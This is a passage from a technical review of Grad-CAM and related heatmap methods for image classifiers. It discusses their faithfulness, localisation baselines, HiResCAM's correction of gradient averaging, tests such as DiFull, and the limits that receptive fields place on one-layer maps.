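Grad-CAM matched occlusion maps better than the other methods Selvaraju and colleagues tried, and they conclude that it is more faithful than all existing methods. But its correlation with those maps was weak, at 0.254, and occlusion maps are an imperfect standard because they change with the size of the patch. For their displayed examples, they chose patches of 35×35 pixels as a trade-off between sharpness and a smooth appearance. In a related test on 1,374 question-image pairs, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.136 with records of where people looked to answer the question, which is better than chance but lower than the correlation with occlusion maps.

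Besides the study in which online workers told classes apart, the Grad-CAM paper reports one on trust. Fifty-four workers compared AlexNet's and VGG-16's explanations for the same photographs, all of which both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. The scale ran from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

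So people could pick the better network from its explanations, but most of that ability didn't depend on Grad-CAM. Both studies also tested Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heatmap that most people now use. The trust study doesn't show whether the workers saw that VGG-16 relied on better evidence or just preferred its pictures.

### A box drawn without looking

Objects in ImageNet photographs are often large and central, so a localisation score needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores the image. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) use a central rectangle covering half the image's area as this baseline. They gave each method the true class, so the errors below come only from the boxes. The heatmaps come from GoogLeNet.

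| Box | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| Central rectangle | 46.3% |
| Pixel gradients | 41.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masking network | 36.9% |

The central rectangle beat both CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces the score back to the pixels and had an error of 57.8%. Dabkowski and Gal did not list Grad-CAM, but it can be roughly compared with the rectangle, which is right for 53.7% of all images. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 was right for 62.5% of the images whose class the network recognised. Those images are probably easier than average, so Grad-CAM's real advantage is probably smaller than nine points. Much of the success of heatmaps at finding objects in ImageNet therefore comes from photographers' habit of centring their subjects.

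The brightness threshold for drawing the box also matters. Choe and colleagues found that published methods had set it differently, in some cases using the test images. They compared CAM with five later methods that tried to make the network respond to more of the object by changing its architecture or its training images. They used one protocol for all six, choosing settings on a small separate set of images with annotated locations, and found no major improvement over CAM. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces their figures, in which CAM averaged 62.4% on ImageNet across three networks and the later methods ranged from 61.2% to 62.6%.

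Newer papers still report gains over Grad-CAM. *Region-CAM* (2025) introduces a method of that name and compares it with Grad-CAM and two of its descendants, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, using VGG-16 on ImageNet. Region-CAM localised better at every threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the result. The challenge score is also less of a problem here because every method used the same classifier. However, the comparison didn't include a central rectangle, so it remains unclear how much of any method's score required information from the image.

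Medical images are a harder test because a lesion is seldom large and central. Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, applied eleven related methods to a ResNet-18 that detected nine conditions in chest X-rays of dogs. Three veterinarians picked the best map in each set and scored the others relative to it on location and colouring. Grad-CAM's average score was 2.068, compared with 2.571 for the best method, EigenGradCAM, and 1.858 for the worst, XGradCAM. The standard deviations were all above 1, and the methods differed significantly for only three of the nine conditions.

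The colours often lay roughly where the veterinarians expected the disease, but Dusza and colleagues conclude that the maps did little to increase diagnostic confidence. They suggest that one cause is the final 7×7 grid, which blurs small nodules and thickened airways. A rough patch is good enough for an enlarged heart, but it may mislead for changes in the lung tissue, where a small shift in position can point to a different diagnosis. The study had three raters who agreed only moderately, so the ranking of methods is uncertain, and the modest scores for all of them are the more useful finding.

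### Finding the cat when the answer is "airliner"

VGG-16 classified an altered photograph of a cat and a dog as an airliner with near certainty, but the Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted this as robustness. It is also the clearest example of a map locating an object without explaining the network's decision.

The way softmax works suggests a less flattering reading. The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

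p(tiger cat) / p(airliner) = exp(S(tiger cat) − S(airliner))

A probability of 6.5×10⁻¹⁷ for "tiger cat" means that its score was about 37 below the score for "airliner". An attacker can open such a gap by raising the airliner score, without removing the evidence for a cat. Grad-CAM works backwards from the cat score alone, so its map shows which regions support "tiger cat", a class the network did not choose. A map for "airliner" would have shown which regions supported the network's decision, but Selvaraju and colleagues show maps only for the two animals.

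The attack also changed the animals' scores. Before it, "boxer" was more probable than "tiger cat". Afterwards, "boxer" had a probability of 1.1×10⁻²⁰, and "tiger cat" was about 6,000 times more probable than that. The ratio depends only on the two animals' scores, so at least one of them must have changed considerably. Both maps still looked right. A map that is unaffected by such a change is dependable for locating things, but for the same reason it can't show that the scores changed.

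Something similar happens without an attacker. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and the ResNet-50 that Karjauv tested classified only 7.2% of them correctly. But in 38.9% of the photographs, the correct class scored highest in at least one of the 49 cells. Requiring only one cell out of 49 is a lenient test, but the gap suggests that the network often has local evidence for the right answer and loses it when it averages the cells. A map of the correct class may therefore mark the object clearly even when the network's prediction is wrong.

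A correct prediction with the object marked can also mislead. For the class "basketball", Karjauv found that Swin, a transformer network, scored the correct class highest somewhere on the ball in every image. When Karjauv covered the ball, the class still scored highest somewhere in the background in 96% of the images, apparently because of the players and the court. A localisation test would count the ball as found, although the network hardly depended on it. Such figures need some caution, because covering part of an image can create false evidence. In one photograph of a spider, the covering patch caused cells showing only web to switch to "garden spider", even after an image generator had removed the spider.

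Grad-CAM can also mark the right place when the classifier is using the wrong feature there, as with a classifier that told doctors from nurses by their faces and hair. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal validity, which means that changing the marked region changes the prediction, from causability, which means that the explanation helps an expert reach a meaningful understanding. An explanation can have one without the other. Overlap with a human outline is closer to causability, because it measures agreement with what a person considers relevant.

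### U-Nets and vision transformers

The advice to use the last convolutional layer assumes a network that shrinks its grid until it gives a single answer. A U-Net instead gives an answer for every pixel, for instance to outline a tumour. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the grids to a bottleneck, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges them again. Its last convolutional layers are therefore next to a full-size output.

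Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, used a U-Net to find the tips of fatigue cracks in metal. Maps from the final decoder layers were uninformative, which they attribute to sparse values and little variation between features, so they took their maps from the encoder and the bottleneck. Grad-CAM explains a single number, but a U-Net produces one per pixel, so they averaged the crack-tip scores over the whole output. Both choices affected the heatmaps, as did the choice among Grad-CAM-style methods, whose heatmaps differed from one another more than they usually do for classifiers.

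A segmentation network's output already outlines the object, so a heatmap is more useful for showing what evidence the network uses elsewhere in the image. Talies and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for two networks that placed a crack tip similarly. The map for an ordinary U-Net followed the crack behind the tip, where the measurements tend to contain artefacts. The map for ParallelNets lay ahead of the tip, where fracture theory predicts a characteristic stress field. Both maps would score poorly if judged by overlap with the crack tip, but the difference between them matters to an engineer.

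A program can also apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, which has no convolutional grid at the end. The transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, turns an image of 224×224 pixels into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. The program arranges these tokens in a 14×14 grid that matches the positions of their patches, which gives 768 feature maps. From there, the formula is the same as for a convolutional network.

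Many transformers, including the usual ViT-B/16, also have a class token, which collects information from the other tokens. It belongs to no patch, so the program has to leave it out of the grid. The classifier takes only the class token as input, so the patch tokens that come out of the last block don't influence the score. Their gradients are zero, and the map is blank. The user therefore has to choose a point before the last exchange of information between tokens. Transformers that average their patch tokens, such as Swin, don't have this problem, and Karjauv notes that even the original CAM works on them without changes.

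A cell's position is less informative in a transformer, however, because tokens exchange information through self-attention, which in ViT-B/16 can connect any two patches in a single step. Karjauv compared Swin and MaxViT, which mixes convolution with attention, with three convolutional networks. Swin and MaxViT gave the correct class the top score in at least one background cell in about 90% of images, compared with 35 to 55% for the convolutional networks. When Karjauv covered the object, the rate for Swin and MaxViT fell to between 36 and 38%, so most of those background cells had probably received their evidence from the object. A bright cell beside a cat may therefore contain information about the cat, but the heatmap does not show where that information came from.

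## Checking whether the network used the highlighted places

A Grad-CAM map can highlight a place that the network did not use, or one that lowered the class's score. Part of this problem comes from averaging the gradients within each feature map rather than from using a single layer. Removing the averaging error doesn't require looking at any other layer.

### Two cells and one average

Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 3, and the gradient of the class score is +4 at the left cell and −2 at the right cell. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells the value 3, although the right cell lowers the score. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead gives +12 for the left cell and −6 for the right.

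| Cell | Value | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Value × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | +4 | 3 | 12 |
| Right | 3 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

If the score is a weighted sum of these two cells, it is 12 − 6 = 6, and deleting the right cell would raise it to 12. The Grad-CAM values also add up to 6, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. The totals match only because the two cells hold the same value. If the right cell held 5, the score would be 2, but the Grad-CAM values would be 3 and 5, so the map would be brightest at the cell that lowers the score.

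The final ReLU doesn't help, because it removes only negative cells and the averaging has already made the right cell positive.

Averaging can also give credit to a cell that has no effect. With gradients of +4 and 0, the average is +2 and both cells get the value 6. This version of the fault is easier to test for, because researchers can disconnect part of a network and know that it had no influence.

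### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), which leaves out the average:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

Cai later derived this expression as a cell's approximate Shapley value. HiResCAM uses the same display steps as Grad-CAM and takes the same amount of computation. Unlike Grad-CAM, it keeps the position of each gradient. Despite its name, a HiResCAM map has exactly as many cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer.

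Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, every cell of every feature map has its own weight, and b is a constant:

S = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient at each cell is wₖ(i, j). H(i, j) is therefore the sum of the terms that position (i, j) contributes to the score, and the cells of H add up to S − b. Grad-CAM replaces the weights of each feature map with their average, so it corresponds to a calculation the network did not perform.

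The proof doesn't cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, because the ReLUs between those layers make the effect of one cell depend on the others. For example, let the score be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), with both cells at 3. The score is 2 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell the value 3. Deleting either cell, or both, lowers the score by only 2. HiResCAM's values are therefore approximate in these networks, though it still avoids the worst error, since any cell with no connection to the score has a zero gradient and gets a value of zero.

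For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with the final layers it requires or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer. They knew of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for every architecture. This seems not to have changed much. The 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* finds no weighting rule that is guaranteed to be faithful, gives high resolution, needs little computation and works on any model.

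### How different the maps look

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They trained them on 7,087 photographs and tested them on the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012.

For every class, the average distance between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the network used was 0. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet. HiResCAM's zeros were guaranteed by the proof that its map is the correct answer for these networks, so the figures only show how far Grad-CAM departs from that answer.

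Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap was 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap should never decide which explanation is correct.

Online workers also compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet, giving 3,750 judgements. For most classes, they more often described the Grad-CAM patch as bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, 71% of the answers called the Grad-CAM patch bigger and 14% the HiResCAM patch. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM patch bigger and 68% the HiResCAM patch. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene.

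People who choose a method by how sensible its maps look may therefore prefer the less faithful one. An unfaithful map can also make a network look worse than it is. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, whereas HiResCAM marked the lungs for the same network and scans. A doctor might have rejected the network because of an error in the Grad-CAM maps. These are selected examples, and Draelos and Carin don't report how often such cases occur.

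### Four photographs with separate classifiers

A heatmap is hard to check on an ordinary photograph because nobody knows in advance which places the network used. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) avoids this problem with a test called DiFull, in which most of the image provably cannot affect the score.

One test uses a 2×2 grid of four ImageNet photographs. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each has its own classifier, which receives only that photograph's feature maps. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, and the method being tested explains the top-left classifier's score for that class. Any highlighting outside the top-left photograph is an error, even on the matching object at the bottom right. The result is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the top-left photograph,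 which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an evenly spread one.

The test needs separate classifiers. In an older test, a single classifier receives the whole grid, and each photograph shows a different class. If a map for one breed of dog also marks another breed in the opposite corner, the map may be right, because the breeds share features and the network may have used both animals.

Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. Rao and colleagues first ran the test on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method, and found the same pattern on five more networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They trace the error to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gave nearly perfect results at the same layer, so using only one layer cannot explain the difference.

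The failure on ResNets comes from how DiFull modifies the network, and the same error cannot occur at the last layer of a ResNet in normal use. An ordinary ResNet averages its last feature maps over the whole image, so the gradient for each feature map is the same at every position. DiFull instead averages over one photograph at a time. If each photograph has 7×7 cells, the gradient for feature map k is wₖ/49 in the top-left photograph and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these to wₖ/196 and applies that weight to all four photographs, so its map is wrong for the modified network.

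Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is artificial. They tried a more natural version, in which the classifiers stay separate but receptive fields can cross the borders between photographs, and got similar results. They describe passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't check whether a method marks the right things inside the top-left photograph.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

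Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a variant of VGG-16 whose classifier could not use part of the last convolutional grid. The grid has 14×14 cells, and all the weights connecting its bottom nine rows to the classifier were kept at zero from the start of training. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with 66.5% top-1 accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction.

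Blocking nine of the 14 rows (64%) removes the influence of only the lowest 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. The five remaining rows still respond to the pixels above those because their receptive fields reach further down.

The researchers made 100 composite images, each with an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. They also generated 100 images of two animals stacked on top of each other. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Scores here are that ratio multiplied by 100, so a correct map scores 0 and an evenly coloured map would score 49.

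| Method | Composite images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's score for the image masked with that map, and Ablation-CAM by how much the score falls when the map is removed. Both still highlighted the blind strip because they assign one weight to an entire feature map. This fault can therefore affect any method that does so, however carefully it chooses the weight, and not just methods that average gradients.

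Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a small untrained network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive at every cell whose patch of the image is not completely black, even in the ignored half. This is partly because the sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU keeps only the positive sums. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so the experiment matters more.

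HiResCAM's maps can still mislead, despite its perfect score. They were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. The other 37% could affect the network's score through the receptive fields of cells higher up. The maps correctly showed that the cells in the blocked rows had no influence, but a person looking at the enlarged map would wrongly conclude that the pixels underneath had none either. This error comes from using one layer, and changing the weights cannot fix it.

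### How much the average discards

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, described the averaging step geometrically. Put all the gradients of a layer into a table G, with one row for each of the Z cells and one column for each feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every column with a constant column that holds its average:

G_avg = (1/Z) · **1** · **1**ᵀ · G

Here **1** is a column of Z ones. The operation projects each column onto the spatially uniform direction, keeping the part that is the same in every cell and discarding the rest. In the two-cell example, the column (4, −2) splits into (1, 1) and (3, −3), and Grad-CAM keeps only (1, 1). The squared entries of the original column add up to 20 and those of (1, 1) add up to 2, so averaging discards 90% of the squared gradient.

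The discarded part limits how well the map can predict changes in the score. If the feature maps change by a small amount ΔA, the score changes by approximately ⟨G, ΔA⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. A map that uses weights W instead of G implies a change of ⟨W, ΔA⟩. The error satisfies

|⟨G, ΔA⟩ − ⟨W, ΔA⟩| ≤ ‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. HiResCAM uses W = G, which makes the bound zero. Grad-CAM uses W = G_avg. In the two-cell example, deleting the right cell raises the score by 6, but Grad-CAM's weight implies a fall of 3. The error is 9, and the bound is √18 × 3, or about 12.7.

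Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues then ask whether a different single spatial pattern would do better than the uniform one. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks G into patterns of decreasing strength σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. Each pattern combines one arrangement over the cells with one set of weights for the feature maps. Keeping only the strongest pattern gives the smallest error that any single pattern can achieve, and Grad-CAM cannot beat it:

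‖G − G_avg‖ ≥ √(σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The two sides are equal exactly when no arrangement is stronger than the uniform one. The paper's abstract says, more loosely, that they are equal only when the gradient is spatially flat. They can also be equal when it is not. Suppose one feature map has gradients of 3 and 3 in two cells, and another has 1 and −1. No arrangement is stronger than the uniform one, so the two sides are equal, yet averaging still replaces the second map's gradients with zero. The error vanishes only if the gradients are flat within every feature map.

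On real images, the strongest pattern accounted for only 30 to 35% of the squared gradient, so averaging must have discarded at least 65%. This loss may be less serious than it sounds, because the bound describes the worst possible change to the feature maps, and gradients do no harm where a feature map is zero.

The differences between the two methods were modest. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared them at the same layer of EfficientNet classifiers, on brain scans with tumours and on PASCAL VOC photographs. The deletion score in the table is the average class probability as pixels are removed, from most to least important in the heatmap, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added in the same order, so higher is better.

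| Images and measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans: brightest point inside tumour | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Brain scans: deletion | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Brain scans: insertion | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Photographs: brightest point inside object | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Photographs: deletion | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Photographs: insertion | 0.84 | 0.85 |

HiResCAM did better in every row, but the deletion and insertion scores come from only 180 images per collection, and removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data. The averages also give little information about the worst individual maps, which users should worry about.

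Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a method that keeps only the strongest one to three patterns of G. At the same layer, it located tumours and objects better than HiResCAM on most measures, even though it reproduces the gradients less exactly.

### When averaging makes no difference

If the chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling, all the gradients within a feature map are equal, as in the derivation of CAM. This is true whatever layers follow the pooling, because the score depends on each feature map only through its average. One feature map therefore cannot have gradients of both +4 and −2, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. The last block of a ResNet feeds into this kind of pooling, which Karjauv notes is widely used in modern image classifiers. Many people who use Grad-CAM at the usual layer will never encounter the averaging fault, although it can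 return if they choose an earlier layer.

In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malicious programs into images and trained MobileNetV2 networks to recognise the malware family. On maps scaled from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differed by an average of 4×10⁻⁸ and at most 3×10⁻⁷, which is the size of rounding errors. The networks apply global average pooling directly after the explained layer, which is enough to make the maps identical. Bhavikatti and Stamp instead credit the small 7×7 grid, but a small grid can't be the reason, since the methods disagree completely in the example with two cells.

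Whether the two methods agree also depends on where a program reads the feature maps. EfficientNet normally ends in global average pooling too, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the feature maps before the final activation function. That function changes each cell by a different factor, so the gradients are no longer equal. This would explain why the two methods differed in their tests.

Agreement between the maps rules out only the averaging fault. Bhavikatti and Stamp subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for eight ways of turning programs into images. The differences ranged from 0.053 to 0.229, so some maps identified influential pixels much better than others, even though averaging had harmed none of them. Some of the spread may come from the networks themselves, whose accuracy ranged from 43% to 69%. But even with a perfect classifier, a 7×7 map would have only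 49 cells, each with a wide receptive field.

### A procedure for finding the fault

The check needs only the feature maps and gradients that Grad-CAM has already computed, plus a few partial runs of the network.

1. Look at what follows the chosen layer. If it is global average pooling, with no activation function or other layer in between, stop, because averaging has changed nothing.
2. Otherwise, compute HiResCAM at the same layer. In the Grad-CAM code, this means replacing `alpha[k] * A[k]` with `G[k] * A[k]`, multiplied cell by cell.
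3. Compare the two grids before the ReLU and before any rescaling, which can hide a difference in sign or size. Note the cells where Grad-CAM is clearly positive and HiResCAM is zero or negative.
4. Set those cells to zero in every feature map and run the remaining layers again. If the score stays the same or rises, Grad-CAM marked places that did not support the class. In the two-cell example, zeroing the right cell raises the score from 6 to 12.

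Zeroing cells can produce combinations of values that did not occur in training, so a very small change in the score is weak evidence about whether the network used those cells. Zeroing the suspicious cells both one at a time and together also helps, because in a network like VGG-16 their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. If the fault is present, HiResCAM is the better map at that layer, though its values are exact only when a single fully connected layer follows.

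## What a map from one layer leaves out

HiResCAM removes the averaging error, and that error never arises at the last layer of a ResNet. Even without it, a one-layer map shows only how the class score depends on the cells of the chosen layer, not how the earlier layers computed the values in those cells.

### Splitting the network in two

Cut the network at the chosen layer, and call the part before the cut φ and the part after it g. For an image x,

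A = φ(x) and S = g(A)

where A is the stack of feature maps and S the class score. The cut can fall at any layer, and *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses the word "slice" for it. Rao and colleagues use the split to define how much of a network an attribution method explains. A method that traces the score back to the pixels has nothing in φ, so g is the entire network. Grad-CAM in its usual form has all the convolutional layers in φ and treats them as preprocessing, as if A were the network's real input.

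The formula for Grad-CAM contains only A and the gradient ∂S/∂A, and the gradient comes from g. The weights inside φ affect the heatmap only through the values of A they produce for this image. If two networks have the same g and produce the same feature maps for the cat and dog photograph, their Grad-CAM maps are identical, even if one network gets its high values around the cat's ear from the ear's outline and the other from the colour of the fur. The two networks could give different answers on a photograph of a cat with different fur.

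In ResNet-50, φ contains 49 of the 50 layers. The rest of the network, g, only takes an average and a weighted sum with 2,048 weights for each class, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer explains little more than the classifier. In VGG-16, φ contains 13 convolutional layers and g contains three fully connected layers. Those three layers hold about 89% of the network's weights, but that share overstates how much of the network Grad-CAM explains, because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position. In both networks, the layers in φ detect features such as ears and stripes from the pixels.

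Looking only at activations ignores how the later layers use them, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. Grad-CAM's channel weights fix that problem but add nothing about the earlier layers.

### Why one layer can account for the whole score

A defender of one-layer maps can argue that they omit nothing important. If every layer takes its input only from the layer before, φ can affect the score only by changing A, so two images with the same A get the same score, however different they look. If an early layer detects an edge and later layers discard that information before A, the edge doesn't affect the score and, on this view, doesn't belong in the explanation.

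Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give this argument an exact form. They start from integrated gradients and its straight path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x. Every small step along the path changes the values in a hidden layer, and those changes move the output F. By the chain rule,

dF = Σ ∂F/∂y · dy

where the sum runs over all the units y of the layer. Adding up a unit's term along the whole path gives its conductance, the part of the change in output that flows through that unit. The conductances of any single hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so one layer accounts for the entire change.

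For example, suppose an image has one pixel that rises from 0 to 3, and the hidden layer has two units, y₁ = 2x and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1). The score, y₁ − y₂, then rises from 0 to 4. The conductance is 6 for y₁ and −2 for y₂, which add up to 4.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that this total is the same as integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer. A program can therefore run φ forward on the images along the path, record the feature maps, and take gradients through g but not φ. Standard Grad-CAM doesn't generally have this completeness, because of its averaging and final ReLU, but the reply holds in principle for one-layer explanations.

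The reply holds only if the signal cannot bypass the layer. In a ResNet, part of the signal skips each block's convolutions. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the weights of single convolutional layers in a ResNet-34 with random numbers. On three ImageNet photographs, the class scores before and after the replacement were still clearly correlated. When they randomized the last convolutional layer, the explanation from layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The map should therefore come from the output of the last block, where the two routes rejoin.

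Other architectures lack a convenient layer that all the information passes through. In a U-Net, skip connections carry early feature maps directly to the decoder, so a map from the narrowest layer misses what they carry. In a vision transformer with a class token, the map is formed only from the patch tokens, so it misses the information that the class token carries forward from earlier blocks.

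Even where nothing bypasses the layer, its features can fully account for the score without explaining how the network reached it. Other layers give equally complete accounts in terms of different features, perhaps edges in one and ears in another. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductances for 5,484 filters in several hidden layers of a GoogLeNet-style network. One filter in an early block responded to glare and one in a middle block to red regions, and both mattered for photographs with different labels. Across 100 ImageNet images, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction. A developer would want to know if a prediction depended on glare, but a map from the last layer can only mark the shiny region, without showing that the glare mattered.

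### From cells back to pixels

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a single layer, but a person looking at the heatmap sees pixels. Enlarging the map to cover the image assumes that each cell's evidence came from the pixels underneath it. A five-pixel image shows how this assumption can fail.

Let all the pixels be 0 except pixel 5, which is 6. The network's only filter covers five pixels and has weights 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each cell copies the pixel two places to its right. The network fills in zeros beyond the edge of the image. The classifier reads only cell 3, so the score is 6.

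| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature map cell | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the score if the pixel becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both methods mark cell 3, which is correct for g, because setting that cell to zero takes the score to 0. The map would therefore pass the check for the averaging fault. But the grid is as wide as the image, so the coloured patch lands on pixel 3, even though the evidence came from pixel 5 and no change to pixel 3 can affect the score.

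The chain rule shows which step is missing:

∂S/∂x(5) = ∂S/∂A(3) · ∂A(3)/∂x(5) = 1 · 1

Grad-CAM computes gradients like the first factor, the derivative of g, but not the second, the derivative of φ. No choice of channel weights can make up for this, because the feature maps don't show which pixels their values came from. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' method, a unit's total conductance can likewise be computed without the derivatives of φ, but dividing that total among the pixels requires them.

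#### How far a cell can see

Trained filters seldom copy a single distant pixel, but cells deep in a network can draw on a very large area. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field for a network without branches as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Every stride of 2 doubles what each later layer adds to the receptive field. In a network with branches, the path with the largest receptive field determines the overall size.

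| Network | Receptive field of a final cell | Distance between neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 pixels | 32 pixels |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 32 pixels |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 pixels | 32 pixels |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 pixels | 32 pixels |

On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the receptive field of the leftmost cell in ResNet-50 extends past the right edge. Each of the 49 cells can therefore depend on every pixel, although the enlarged map places each cell's value over a block about 32 pixels wide. In VGG-16, the leftmost cell's receptive field covers only a little more than half the width of the photograph.

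These figures are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that only a fraction of the theoretical field has much influence, and that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape. Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the number of paths from each pixel to the cell. With two layers of filters three pixels wide, the central pixel has three paths to the cell, its immediate neighbours have two each and the outermost pixels have one each. The pixels under a cell therefore usually count for more than distant ones, so enlarging the map is a reasonable approximation. This also helps explain why Grad-CAM patches land on objects so often.

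Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the approximation directly. They took one cell of a 7×7 grid and changed the image in 500 small steps to push all the cell's values towards zero. The pixels that changed most show where the cell is sensitive. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part, such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. They also compared three face-recognition networks on a profile photograph. The top row of cells drew on fairly fixed local areas in the shallowest network, but on the centre of the face in the two deeper ones. An enlarged map from either deeper network would therefore put evidence from the centre of the face near the top of the picture.

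Zhang and Günther conclude that heatmaps of this kind are unreliable, but they illustrate the shift with selected images and don't measure how often it occurs. Some inward shift is also unavoidable for cells at the border, because part of their receptive field lies outside the image. Their procedure began as a way to fool networks, so it finds pixels where a change has a large effect, which may differ from the pixels that produced the original value. Their examples are good reason to distrust the exact position of a bright cell in a deep network, particularly near the border, but they don't show that most patches are in the wrong place.

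### Comparing methods at the same layer

The split also affects comparisons between methods. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with pixel gradients, Grad-CAM explained only the layers after the last convolution, while the pixel gradients explained the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM's task is much easier, so they designed a comparison called ML-Att that applies every method at the same layers.

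Their localisation test uses 2×2 grids and the same scoring as DiFull, but one classifier receives the whole grid, and the four ImageNet photographs come from different classes. They used only photographs the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method.

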